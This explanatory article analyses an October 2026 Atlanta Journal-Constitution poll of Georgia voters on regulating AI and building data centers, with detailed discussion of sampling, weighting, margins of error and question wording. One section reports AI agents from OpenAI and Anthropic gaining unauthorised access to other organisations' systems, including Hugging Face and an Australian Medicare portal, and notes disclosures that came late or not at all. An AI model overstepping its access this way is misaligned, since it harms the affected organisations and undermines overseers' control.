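# The October 2026 Atlanta Journal-Constitution Poll on AI Regulation and Data Centers in Georgia

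## The poll and the moment it was taken

The October 2026 Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll is a telephone survey of 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. Most of the attention went to its figures on the races for governor and US Senate, but three of its questions dealt with technology. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that nearly seven in ten respondents, including 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats, believed the US government should do more to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) rather than have the companies regulate themselves. Asked about data centers for AI, 61% of all respondents opposed building more. The partisan gap was wider on this question, with 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed.

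The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC), a news organization, commissioned the poll. The University of Georgia's School of Public and International Affairs conducted it, interviewing voters from October 7 to 15, 2026. The poll defined likely voters as registered Georgians with a recent voting record who said they would definitely or probably vote in November.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC) released the results in stages. Its story on the governor's race, *AJC poll* (2026), appeared a little over two weeks before Election Day on November 3. The AI results were out by October 22, when the paper's morning newsletter opened with them and joked about the bipartisan agreement they showed. Early voting had already begun by then.

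### Regulation, self-regulation and data centers

Regulating an industry means setting legally binding rules for companies, with an authority that checks compliance and can penalize violations. For AI, such rules could require companies to test a system before releasing it, report accidents, or get a license to operate. The poll question was about the US government, so the result concerns federal rules, not ones that Georgia might write.

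Self-regulation means that a company sets and enforces its own rules without a legal duty to do so. The company may take those rules seriously, and several AI companies publish long safety policies, but it can also loosen them when they become expensive. Self-regulation was a real policy option when the poll's interviews began, because in late September President Donald Trump and leading figures from six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would "self-police", in Trump's words.

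Georgia's state government has rules on AI, but they mainly govern its own employees. The state set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence in 2023, and under its policy staff must, for example, get approval before using an AI tool and avoid putting private data at risk. Lawmakers have been more cautious about regulating companies. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia wrestles with how to govern AI without stifling innovation* (2026) reported in May that the White House had warned states against "onerous and excessive" AI laws.

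A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computer servers. Ordinary ones store files and keep websites running. Those built for AI hold chips that train and run AI models. They can use as much electricity as a small city, and the largest use far more. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, is planning one in Effingham County, near Savannah, that could eventually need up to 3.2 gigawatts, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia data center boom brings billions — and growing backlash*. Three large nuclear reactors produce about that much.

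Georgia already has more than 200 data centers of all sizes, according to a count by the research firm Baxtel cited in the Statesboro Herald's *Resistance to data centers fuels flood of Georgia bills targeting the industry*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How will Georgia's data center deluge fare after midterm elections?* (2026) reported that metro Atlanta now leads the country in building new ones. Many respondents could have seen one under construction, so the question about data centers was probably less abstract to them than the one about regulation.

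### AI incidents in the months before the poll

In the summer and early autumn before the interviews, AI companies repeatedly disclosed that their own systems had broken into other people's computers. Most of these cases involved AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own by running programs and using websites, rather than only replying to messages as a simple chatbot does.

The case that set off the rest became public on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, during internal testing, its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident".

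Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions. Later in July, it announced that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake gave the models access to the open internet. On September 9, it reported a fourth case, from January, that its first review had missed, according to the Straits Times article *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

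Two weeks later, on September 24, Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorized access in June to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. The agent had been researching public spending on medical care. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was angry partly about the delay. OpenAI did not notify his government until September 10, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Then on October 1, six days before the first interviews in Georgia, news broke that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* put the amount of data still under review at roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes).

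These episodes bear on the poll's question more directly than most AI news because they show self-regulation at work, for better and worse. Anthropic searched its own records, published what it found and hired an outside research firm, METR, to investigate. OpenAI notified the affected organizations. But in early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, an incident OpenAI had chosen not to disclose. A voter who followed this news could reasonably have concluded that outsiders learn of such failures when the company is ready to tell them or when a reporter finds out.

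The hacks did not create the demand for AI regulation, though they may have hardened opinions or given people better examples. In May, two months before the Hugging Face disclosure, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that nearly 78% of likely Democratic primary voters and 67% of likely Republican primary voters supported federal rules on AI. The October figures were 82% and 61%. The two polls are not strictly comparable, since primary voters tend to be more committed partisans than people who vote only in November. Even so, large majorities in both parties wanted federal rules before the summer's news, and the Republican figure shows no sign of a jump after it.

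The AJC also reported a much larger number, more than 260 incidents worldwide so far in 2026 in which AI systems had caused, or nearly caused, some kind of harm. The figure comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of "harms or near harms" maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative. It directly follows a sentence about cyberattacks by AI agents, so a quick reader could mistake it for a count of those attacks.

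*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries added to the database from May through July. Only 11 concern agents and cybersecurity, although several agent cases from late July came too late to be included. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25, and accidents with robots, self-driving cars and other physical systems for 18. In one entry, scammers used a fake image of a missing puppy to get a vet payment from a couple in Florida.

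The total also doesn't measure how often AI does harm. Atherton warned against reading the clusters that way, since they partly reflect what the database's editors happened to be researching. For example, the batch contains a long run of cases from Kosovo because Atherton got interested in an election there and worked backward through the local press. Entries can also be old, and one of the 148 is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. The 260 figure is good evidence that people are reporting many different harms from AI, but it isn't a reliable guide to a rate or a trend.

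The mix of cases suggests that voters who asked for regulation may have had impersonation in mind. Georgians are far more likely to get a call or see a video that imitates someone they trust than to deal with a rogue agent on a company's servers. When the AJC spoke to voters in May, Jacob Sheridan, a math teacher from Floyd County, called AI's ability to impersonate people "potentially terrifying".

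### Georgia in October 2026

The poll also came in the last weeks of a hard-fought campaign. Republicans had held the governor's office since 2003, and the popular Republican incumbent, Brian Kemp, was leaving. Their nominee was Rick Jackson, a billionaire healthcare executive who had spent at least $108 million of his own money to win the primary. His Democratic opponent, former Atlanta mayor Keisha Lance Bottoms, went on to win. In the US Senate race, Jon Ossoff, the only Democratic senator seeking reelection in a state Trump had carried in 2024, faced Republican congressman Mike Collins.

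The candidates for governor differed on data centers. Bottoms called for a statewide pause on new ones, while Jackson wanted guardrails but said communities should make their own decisions. Earlier that year, state legislators had proposed seven bills on data centers, and in July the Atlanta suburb of Chamblee began a 180-day pause on accepting applications for new ones.

That campaign may help explain why the parties were 32 points apart on data centers but only 21 points apart on regulating AI. Voters often take cues from their party's candidates, and the Democratic nominee had given her party's voters a clear one. This is only a guess, though, because Democrats and Republicans also tend to differ over the environment, and that alone could produce such a gap.

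The third technology question was about law enforcement's use of surveillance cameras, a contentious subject in Georgia, where dozens of officers had recently lost their jobs or faced arrest over alleged misuse of automated license plate readers. Among the voters surveyed, 51% opposed the cameras, 43% supported them and about 5% did not know. Opposition was higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

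### The voters the AJC interviewed

The AJC quoted several voters with the results, and two of them show that people can like AI and still want it regulated. Julie Durham, a 60-year-old Republican from Toccoa in northeast Georgia, jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend. She talks to it out loud and has used it to plan a trip abroad. She is also uneasy about how much it knows about her and where that information goes, and she wants both the government and the companies to be accountable. "I think it's got to be dual," she told the AJC. Her answer doesn't fully match either side of a question that sets the government against the companies.

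Alvanetta Alexander, a 47-year-old Democrat from South Fulton, uses AI at home and in her work as an informatics nurse, a job that combines nursing with managing medical data. She wants outside oversight because of how companies have behaved in the past. When they are asked to regulate themselves, she said, "largely they regulate toward their own interest." She would accept a third party in place of the government, again an option the poll's question did not name.

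Opinions on data centers could be just as mixed. Michael Fleming, a lifelong Democrat from Douglasville, west of Atlanta, supports building them, but only if regulation protects the surrounding community. His support puts him at odds with 79% of his party. Durham called data centers "necessary evils" and did not want to see them as often as she sees a Dollar General, a discount store common across the rural South.

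Interviews like these help a reader see what might lie behind an answer, but they are not evidence for the poll's percentages. The percentages come from 1,000 people whom the university questioned under a fixed procedure, whereas a reporter quotes a handful who are willing to talk and have something vivid to say. The selection was also lopsided. Somewhat more than three in ten respondents did not choose more government regulation, yet nobody quoted in the October story argued for leaving AI companies to regulate themselves. The closest to that view was Morgan Guinyard of DeKalb County, whom the AJC had interviewed in May. She favored modest rules, but she wanted the United States to build the technology first and work out how to make it safe afterward, so that China or Russia would not get there before it.

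## How the voters were chosen and how exact the percentages are

The percentages come from interviews with 1,000 voters. The Survey Research Center at the university's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA) has conducted the AJC's polls since 2018, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describes one standard procedure for them. The center draws a random sample from a list of registered voters, calls them, interviews those who are likely to vote, and weights their answers to match the electorate. The published margin of error of 3.1 points covers only chance differences between random samples and doesn't account for voters who drop out along the way.

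### From the voter list to the interview

The voter list comes from L2, a company that compiles state registration records into a database. A random draw from it can include voters who would never volunteer for an online poll. The list leaves out Georgians who aren't registered, but they can't vote. Since September 2017, Georgia has registered people at driver's license offices unless they opt out. M.V. Hood, the center's director, noted in *AJC Legislative Survey* (2024) that registered voters now resemble the state's adult citizens much more closely as a result.

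L2 adds phone numbers from commercial sources to the list. The poll can't reach voters whose numbers are missing or out of date. Young people and people who move often are probably the hardest to match to a current number.

About 90% of the calls go to cellphones and 10% to landlines, according to the AJC's standing description, though its note on the October poll mentions only that the poll was done by telephone. Hood's *AJC 2024 General Election Survey* (2024), which used the same kind of likely-voter test and also had 1,000 respondents, was conducted by live interviewers who spoke only English. If that was still the practice in October 2026, the poll also left out Georgians who are comfortable only in Spanish or Korean. Some other pollsters now supplement their calls; Fox News (2026), for example, gets about a quarter of its interviews by texting voters a link to an online survey.

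The largest loss probably comes from people who don't pick up or who decline to talk. For comparison, the New York Times and Siena ran a national poll from a voter list in January 2026. According to its method note, which a forum user named Postimo reposted, interviewers made more than 188,000 calls or texts to more than 86,000 voters and completed 1,625 interviews, reaching about 1.9% of the voters they tried. At that rate, the AJC would have had to try about 53,000 people to get its 1,000 interviews. The true number could be quite different, since the national poll also used text messages and offered interviews in Spanish.

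A low response rate doesn't necessarily make a poll inaccurate. Pew Research Center (2017) found that telephone polls still matched high-response, in-person surveys on party, ideology and religion. Newer evidence is less reassuring. Verasight, a survey company with a commercial interest in the question, pointed out that all 81 random-sample polls in its comparison overestimated Joe Biden's share of the vote. It also cited a 2026 analysis by Tyler and colleagues of a large academic election survey from 2020. Almost 37% of the people invited to that survey took part, but Trump supporters were still less likely to respond, and less likely to finish if they did.

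People who talk to pollsters may see AI differently from those who don't, and they may well follow the news more closely. In June 2024, 78% of Hood's respondents said they followed news about government and politics very or somewhat closely. Such people would have heard more than most about the summer's AI hacks. But someone who ignores unknown numbers for fear of scams may be especially worried about AI that imitates voices. The two effects would shift the poll's results in opposite directions, and there is no good evidence on the size of either.

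### The likely-voter test

The AJC counted respondents as likely voters if they had voted in the 2022 general election, the 2024 general election or the 2026 statewide primary, confirmed that they were registered, and said they would definitely or probably vote. Official records can confirm past votes, but some people who say they will vote don't.

The test excludes people who have not voted recently, however eager they are to vote this time. A 19-year-old who was too young to vote in 2024 and skipped the primary would not qualify, nor would someone who first registered over the summer or an occasional voter who last voted in 2020. The test is otherwise lenient: one vote since 2022 is enough, and people who say they will "probably" vote can qualify. By contrast, Marist Poll's *U.S. Presidential Contest* (2024), a September 2024 survey of Georgia, counted only registered voters who said they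 would definitely vote.

Where a pollster draws this line can affect the party balance. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *New poll shows promise and peril for Democrats in key Georgia races* (2026) covered another organization's July poll, in which Bottoms led Jackson by only 2 points among people who had voted in each of the last four general elections, but by 12 among less frequent voters. A test that removes people with no recent voting record therefore probably lowers Democrats' share in a poll, and would lower it more in a year when many newcomers vote. This may be one reason the October poll underestimated Bottoms. The effect on the AI regulation result should be much smaller, because majorities of both parties gave the same answer.

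### Weighting

After the interviews, the center adjusts how much each respondent counts. For example, if voters under 30 made up 15% of the electorate but only 7.5% of the interviews, each of them would count double. The AJC's standing description lists five traits for this adjustment: race, age, sex, education and, since June 2024, party identification.

The center uses a method called raking. It sets the weights so that the sample matches the electorate on one trait, such as race, and then adjusts them to match on the next. Correcting the balance of men and women slightly upsets the balance of races, so the center repeats the adjustments until the sample matches on all the traits at once.

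Party is the contentious trait, and the center did not use it in 2022 because party identification "tends to fluctuate", as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution explained at the time. Unlike race or age, party is partly an opinion, so a pollster who holds it fixed can hide a real change in what voters think. Georgia also doesn't register voters by party, so the pollster has no official count to match and has to estimate the party makeup of an electorate that hasn't voted yet.

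The argument for weighting by party is that one side's supporters may be more willing to answer a poll. In October 2026, 68% of Democrats but only 48% of Republicans told the center's interviewers that they were very enthusiastic about their choices. Enthusiastic voters are presumably more willing to answer questions about the election, so without a party weight the sample could include too many Democrats. Something similar may have happened in the July poll, which appears to be State Navigate's *Georgia 2026 Statewide General Election* (2026), a text-message survey of 448 likely voters. The pollsters had trouble reaching some rural white voters, and their sample was about 8 points more Democratic than the 2024 electorate, a gap they considered too large. After they reweighted the sample, Bottoms still led by 4 points.

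A wrong party target would affect the poll's election results much more than its results on AI and data centers, which divide the parties less. If the true electorate had 5 points more Democrats and 5 points fewer Republicans than the AJC's weighted sample, overall support for regulating AI would rise by only about 1 point, because the parties were 21 points apart on it. Opposition to data centers, with its 32-point gap, would rise by 1.6 points. Jackson's lead over Bottoms would change by about 9 points, because nearly all Democrats and Republicans back their own party's candidate.

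Weighting can't fix everything, though. It assumes that the young voters who answered think like those who didn't, and when few answer, each one's views count for a lot. In two of the center's own polls, which offered the same candidates, Biden's support among voters under 30 rose from 12% in June 2024 to 52% in July, according to Hood's *AJC 2024 Post-Debate General Election Survey* (2024). A real 40-point rise is hard to believe, because between the polls Biden had a debate that was widely seen as a disaster. Chance is also an unlikely cause, since each poll had about 150 people under 30 after weighting, and chance should produce a swing of no more than about 10 points in groups that size. The most likely explanation is that few young people took part and each carried a large weight.

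### Where the 3.1 points come from

The published margin of error depends only on the number of interviews. Imagine that exactly half of all likely voters hold some view. Each randomly chosen voter then has a probability *p* of 0.5 of holding it, and the variance of that single answer is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25. Averaging 1,000 independent answers divides the variance by 1,000. The square root of the result, about 1.6 points, is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's percentage and the true one. About 95 samples in 100 land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, which gives:

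1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1000) = 0.031, or 3.1 points

The margin of error is widest when voters split evenly. For a result of 61%, it is 3.0 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many interviews, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of interviews.

This formula is for a simple random sample, in which everyone counts equally. The AJC poll weights its respondents, so some count more than others, but its published margin of error is exactly what the formula gives. The margin was also 3.1 points in January 2024, before the center started weighting by party, and in June 2024, when it first did so. A margin that accounted for weighting would normally have changed at least slightly.

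Uneven weights make a poll less exact because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which weighting increases the variance. A common approximation is *n* × Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)², where *n* is the number of respondents and *w* is each person's weight. It equals 1 when everyone has the same weight, and 1.25 when half the respondents have a weight of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so in the second case it would rise from 3.1 to about 3.5 points.

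Nobody can calculate the October poll's design effect without the individual weights, but other surveys give an idea of what is normal. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US adults, had a design effect of 1.68. The same design effect would give the AJC poll a margin of error of 3.1 × √1.68, or about 4.0 points, and its 1,000 interviews would be about as precise as a simple random sample of 595. The Annenberg survey used an online panel, so its value is only a stand-in, but other polls had similar values. CNN (2024) reported 1.71 for likely voters in a presidential poll, and the margin AP-NORC Center (2026) published for a May survey of 1,117 adults implies about 1.7.

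The Marist poll, which also covered Georgia, had more likely voters than the AJC's, 1,220, but a wider margin of error, 3.9 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. The likely reason is that Marist allowed for weighting and the AJC did not, rather than that the AJC's smaller poll was more exact. With Marist's design effect, the AJC's margin would be about 4.3 points.

The main results hold even with a margin of error of 4 points. Opposition to data centers would be between 57% and 65%, and support for more regulation of AI would still be around two-thirds or higher. The extra point matters more in a close race, but Jackson's 46% to 45% lead was effectively a tie with either margin. Under the Associated Press guidelines that the AJC cited in 2022, a clear lead must be more than twice the margin of error.

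### How many Republicans, Democrats and independents

Percentages for a single party are less exact because they come from fewer people. Their precision depends on how many Republicans, Democrats and independents were in the sample. In October 2024, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution published its poll's crosstabs, the tables that split answers by group, with the results. As of November 24, 2026, the SPIA Survey Research Center's list of AJC reports still ended with the April 2026 primary polls, so it did not include the October 2026 poll. But the figures for the governor's race allow a rough estimate of each party's share of the sample.

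Jackson had 46% overall, with 94% of Republicans and 38% of independents. Bottoms had 45%, with 93% of Democrats and 43% of independents. The missing piece is how many people crossed over to the other party's candidate. If 3% of each party did, then the shares of Republicans (*R*), Democrats (*D*) and independents (*I*) must satisfy three equations:

0.94*R* + 0.03*D* + 0.38*I* = 0.46

0.03*R* + 0.93*D* + 0.43*I* = 0.45

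*R* + *D* + *I* = 1

The solution is about 34% Republican, 31% Democratic and 36% independent (the sum is 101 because of rounding). It is quite sensitive to the assumption about crossover:

| Crossover in each party | Republicans | Democrats | Independents | Margin for Republicans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 39% | 20% | 4.9 points |
| 3% | 34% | 31% | 36% | 5.3 points |
| 5% | 30% | 27% | 43% | 5.6 points |

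Rounding in the published percentages adds further uncertainty. If nobody crossed over, rounding alone could bring the independent share below 10%, as it was in the center's June 2024 sample (46.2% Republican, 46.2% Democratic and 7.6% independent). But that mix is hard to reconcile with the October 2026 figures. Even with no crossover, it would have given Jackson and Bottoms almost 93% together, and they had 91%. Rounding could close that gap only if nearly every number happened to be rounded in the direction needed.

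Other October results offer a weak check. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that 42% of likely voters approved of Trump's performance, including 85% of Republicans and 31% of independents. To match those figures, about 3% of Democrats would have to approve of him with no crossover, 8% with 3% crossover, and 11% with 5% crossover. The last figure seems high. In the center's July 2024 poll, 6% of Democrats approved of the job Trump had done as president. Support for a presidential run by Raphael Warnock, Georgia's other Democratic senator, suggests something similar. The party figures in FOX 5 Atlanta's *AJC poll finds mixed views on Georgia politicians’ 2028 bids* imply Republican support of 4% with 3% crossover and 1% with none.

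The share of independents therefore seems most likely to be between 20% and 36%. If so, the group has grown a lot since 2024, or the center has changed how it classifies people who call themselves independent but lean toward a party. Pollsters classify these leaners differently, and counting them as partisans makes the independent group considerably smaller.

The margin of error for Republicans hardly depends on the answer. It is about 5 points in every row of the table before allowing for weighting, and nearly 7 with Annenberg's design effect and 3% crossover. That is in line with AP-NORC's survey, which had 412 Republicans and a published margin of 5.9 points for them.

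A majority of Republicans very probably wanted more regulation of AI, since subtracting a 7-point margin of error from the poll's 61% still leaves 54%. The 47% who opposed more data centers could have been either a majority or a minority of the party's voters. The 21-point gap between the parties on AI regulation is well outside its margin of error, which is about 8 points, or 10 after weighting. The gap on data centers was 11 points wider, but that difference is much less certain. Its margin of error is about 10 points, or nearly 13 after weighting, if the two answers are treated as unrelated, so some of the extra partisanship on data centers could be due to chance.

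## What voters were asked about regulating AI, and how they answered

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that nearly seven in ten voters wanted the US government to do more to regulate the use of AI, "rather than the companies regulating themselves". This is a paraphrase, and the newspaper's stories on the October poll don't quote the question itself. The university normally prints every question in full in its reports, but by late November it had not listed one for October, so any analysis of the question has to start from the paraphrase.

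The paraphrase is probably close to what voters heard, since a reporter would have little reason to mention self-regulation unless the interviewers had. The university has also asked the AJC's poll respondents this kind of question before, which pollsters call forced-choice because respondents must pick between two stated positions. In January 2024, Hood's interviewers asked voters whether they came closer to thinking that supporting Israel is in the national interest of the United States or that it isn't.

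### What "more" regulation could mean

The AJC asked only about the US government, so a voter who would rather see Georgia's legislature act had no obvious way to say so. Voters do distinguish between federal and state regulation. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in a national poll from May 2026, 51% said the federal government should have a great deal of responsibility for regulating AI, and 39% said the same of state governments.

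Many people evidently want the government to do more to regulate AI but expect it to do the job badly. In January, Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

The word "more" also has no stated baseline. Jacob Sheridan, the math teacher from Floyd County, told the AJC in May that the government should do more, saying, "You regulate every new industry." Morgan Guinyard, who wanted only modest rules, could have given the same answer. A voter who thinks there are no federal AI rules may be asking for a first step, while one who thinks federal agencies already supervise the companies closely is asking for a lot of regulation.

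Some pollsters let people say that the current amount of regulation is fine. Columbia Gorge News (2026) published results from a June poll by The Center Square, a news service, in which 45% said there was "too little" government regulation of AI, 23% said "about the right amount" and 13% said "too much". Voters who held the middle view had no obvious answer to the AJC's question. They might have chosen self-regulation because they didn't want more government, or government regulation because they didn't trust the companies.

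In another national survey from 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% of Americans said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents. That is close to the AJC's result, which suggests the AJC's figure isn't inflated by about 20 points. Chance can't explain a 20-point difference between two polls of this kind, so the samples or the treatment of unsure respondents probably contributed.

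The AJC's paraphrase refers to regulating the *use* of AI, and Georgians had seen prominent examples of that use by October. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026) reported that Mike Collins's Senate campaign made a fake video of Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram. State senator Greg Dolezal, who was running for lieutenant governor, used AI to depict armed Muslims terrorizing a Georgia suburb. That spring, Governor Kemp signed a law that stops health insurers from relying solely on AI to decide what they cover.

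A voter could want rules for how campaigns and insurers use AI without having a view on how OpenAI trains its models. The phrase about companies regulating themselves seems to refer to AI developers, but it could also include insurers.

### How a forced choice affects the answers

The usual alternative to a forced-choice question is to read out a single statement and ask whether people agree. One statement in MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*, for example, was that AI "should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection". Some people will agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less thought. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. It raises support for whatever the pollster reads out, so a statement in favor of self-regulation would also gain a few points.

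A forced choice largely avoids this problem because respondents can't simply say yes, so it would normally produce a lower figure for regulation than an agree-or-disagree question. But the result then depends on the alternative offered, and few people like the idea of "companies regulating themselves." Guinyard's argument that strict rules could let China or Russia build the technology first would probably have drawn more voters away from regulation.

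There is some evidence that voters would still have favored regulation over a more appealing alternative. In May, Fox News asked voters whether AI regulation should put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first, and they chose the public interest by 80% to 19%. This is only modest support for the AJC's result, because "the public interest" is an attractive phrase and the question assumed there would be regulation.

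The order of the choices can also affect the answers, because people on the phone can't look back at a list and tend to favor the option they heard last. Pollsters often switch the order for half the sample to counter this, but the AJC's stories don't mention whether the university did so. If interviewers always read the options in the order of the paraphrase, with self-regulation last, the effect would have favored self-regulation over the majority answer.

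Neither answer to this question fit the view of Julie Durham, the Toccoa Republican who wanted both the government and the companies to be accountable. She had probably answered it herself, since AJC reporters follow up with dozens of respondents for every poll story, but the paper didn't report her answer. If she chose the government, the poll counted her as wanting federal regulation rather than self-regulation, when she wanted both. If she chose the companies, it counted her as against more government regulation, which would be further from her view.

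She may also have refused to choose. The university's interviewers record some answers that aren't among the choices. In January 2024, 4% of voters called the country's direction "mixed" when asked whether it was on the right or wrong track. The AJC's October story doesn't mention anyone who volunteered "both" on AI.

Voters like Durham may be common. The Fox News poll in May let people rate the government and the tech industry separately. It found that 54% gave the industry a great deal of responsibility and 51% gave the federal government the same rating. Those figures add up to 105%, so at least 5% of voters gave a great deal to both. The overlap is probably much larger, because someone who worries about AI has a reason to hold both responsible.

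Most people who want both federal rules and self-regulation would presumably pick the government when they have to choose, since federal rules don't stop a company from having its own. The AJC's result may therefore overstate how many Georgians reject self-regulation altogether, and is a better measure of how many think it isn't enough.

The AJC didn't report how the other three in ten divided. Some chose self-regulation and others presumably didn't know. On the Israel question in 2024, 9% didn't know. If the same share didn't know here, about 22% of voters favored leaving regulation to the companies, and roughly three times as many favored government regulation.

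An older national poll shows that making it easy to be unsure can turn a two-thirds majority into a minority without anyone changing their mind. In Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey Toplines* (2023), 41% said Congress should be the driving force behind AI policy, 20% said technology companies should, and 39% were not sure. Among people who took a side, Congress got 67%, almost the same as the government's share in Georgia. Congress fell short of a majority overall even though the wording was loaded in its favor. The group campaigns for tougher rules on the industry, and the option for Congress included a line about companies "driven solely by the profit motives".

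### Republicans, Democrats and independents

In October, 61% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted the US government to do more. The AJC didn't publish a figure for independents, but the overall result and the party shares estimated earlier imply one. If "nearly seven in ten" means 69%, and the sample was 33.6% Republican, 30.9% Democratic and 35.6% independent, then support among independents (*x*) must satisfy:

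0.336 × 61 + 0.309 × 82 + 0.356 × *x* = 69

This gives an estimate of about 65% for independents. If no Republicans or Democrats crossed over in the governor's race, the independent share falls to 20% and the estimate to 60%. If the overall figure was really 68%, the estimate would be 62% with the larger independent share and 55% with the smaller one. A majority of independents probably wanted more regulation, and their views were probably closer to those of Republicans than to those of Democrats.

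The Center Square's national poll had the same pattern, with 37% of Republicans, 41% of independents and 53% of Democrats saying there was too little regulation.

The size of the party gap varies widely by question. Voice of the People, which collects survey results on policy, lists the wording of two earlier national questions. Quinnipiac University asked in April 2025 whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI. Pew asked in August 2024 whether people were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) covered a third, by Vanderbilt University, in which Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to favor regulation.

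| Poll | Answer | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, April 2025 | Government is not doing enough | 57% | 83% | 26 points |
| AJC, October 2026 | Government should do more, rather than companies regulating themselves | 61% | 82% | 21 points |
| The Center Square, June 2026 | Too little regulation | 37% | 53% | 16 points |
| Pew, August 2024 | More concerned government will not go far enough | 55% | 65% | 10 points |
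| Vanderbilt, March 2026 | Favor regulating AI | 61% | 56% | −5 points |

Much of this variation is probably due to who was president. Joe Biden was in office when Pew asked its question, and Donald Trump was for all the others. Democrats who told Quinnipiac that the government wasn't doing enough may partly have been criticizing Trump, and Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize him. Vanderbilt's question appears to have been more about regulation itself than about the government's performance, and the usual gap disappeared. This explanation is a guess, since there are only five polls, taken over more than two years.

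If it is right, some of the 21-point gap in Georgia reflects feelings about the administration, since saying the government should be doing more also means saying it has done too little. The parties could be closer on whether AI needs regulation than the October figures suggest.

Local politics may have added to the gap. Nearly all the campaign uses of AI that the AJC described in May came from Republican candidates or groups. When the paper asked the leading Senate campaigns to promise not to use deepfakes showing opponents saying things they never said, only Ossoff's agreed. Democrats in Georgia thus had a partisan reason to want rules, besides their views on the technology.

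### Whether the party gap widened after April

The AJC had asked about AI regulation in the spring, in separate polls of each party's primary voters. The university interviewed 1,000 likely Republican primary voters from April 18 to 26 and 1,000 likely Democratic primary voters from April 23 to 29, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Interactive* (2026) on each poll. Support for regulation was 67% among the Republicans and nearly 78% among the Democrats. In October it was 6 points lower among Republicans and 4 points higher among Democrats, so the gap between the parties had grown from 11 points to 21.

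Chance could have produced some of this. The margin of error for a change between two independent samples combines the uncertainty of both. Using the actual percentages, and assuming 336 Republicans in the October sample, the margin for the Republican change is:

1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 / 1000 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 336) = 0.060, or 6.0 points

The Republican fall is thus of borderline statistical significance, even before allowing for weighting. Rounding alone could determine whether it is significant, since the published figures are consistent with a fall of 5 to 7 points. The table gives the same calculation for Democrats and for the gap, first treating the samples as simple random samples and then applying the design effect of 1.68 from Annenberg's survey.

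| | April | October | Change | Margin before weighting | Margin with design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 67% | 61% | −6 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| Democrats | 78% | 82% | +4 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Party gap | 11 | 21 | +10 | 7.8 | 10.1 |

The rise among Democrats is within its margin of error with or without the design effect from weighting. The evidence that the gap between the parties widened is stronger than the evidence that either party changed, because the two moved in opposite directions. The gap's 10-point increase is clearly outside its margin of error without the design effect, but borderline with it. With the design effect, the margin could be from about 9 to 11 points, depending on how many Republicans and Democrats were in the October sample.

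The university did not interview the same kind of people each time, so the comparisons above are not exact. They also assume that it asked the same question. Georgians can vote in either party's primary (SHRM, 2026), so April's "Republicans" were people who planned to vote in the Republican primary, whatever they called themselves. In Democracy Defense Project's *Survey of Likely 2026 Republican Primary Election Voters* (2026), also from April, 19.5% of such voters in Georgia identified as independents.

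Those independents can't explain the whole fall in Republican support for regulation, though. If they also made up 19.5% of the AJC's April sample, and support among people who called themselves Republicans was already 61%, about 92% of the independents would have had to want regulation for the total to reach 67%. That is hard to believe, because the October figures imply that about 60% to 65% of them wanted it.

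Age is another possible explanation. Voters aged 50 and older cast 68% of the ballots in Georgia's 2026 primary, according to AARP (2026), an advocacy group for older Americans, and general election voters are usually younger. In The Center Square's poll, 55% of people over 65 said there was too little regulation, compared with 37% of those under 30.

But even with a gap that large, support would fall by 6 points only if a third of the electorate switched from the oldest group to the youngest. Vanderbilt found almost no difference by age. A younger electorate should also have lowered support among Democrats, but their support was higher.

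Primary voters may also see the administration differently. In the January Fox News poll, supporters of Trump's MAGA movement were one of the few groups in which a majority, 57%, had confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. If such voters were more common in the Republican primary than among Republicans in general, they could have raised support for federal regulation in April, though by how much is unknown.

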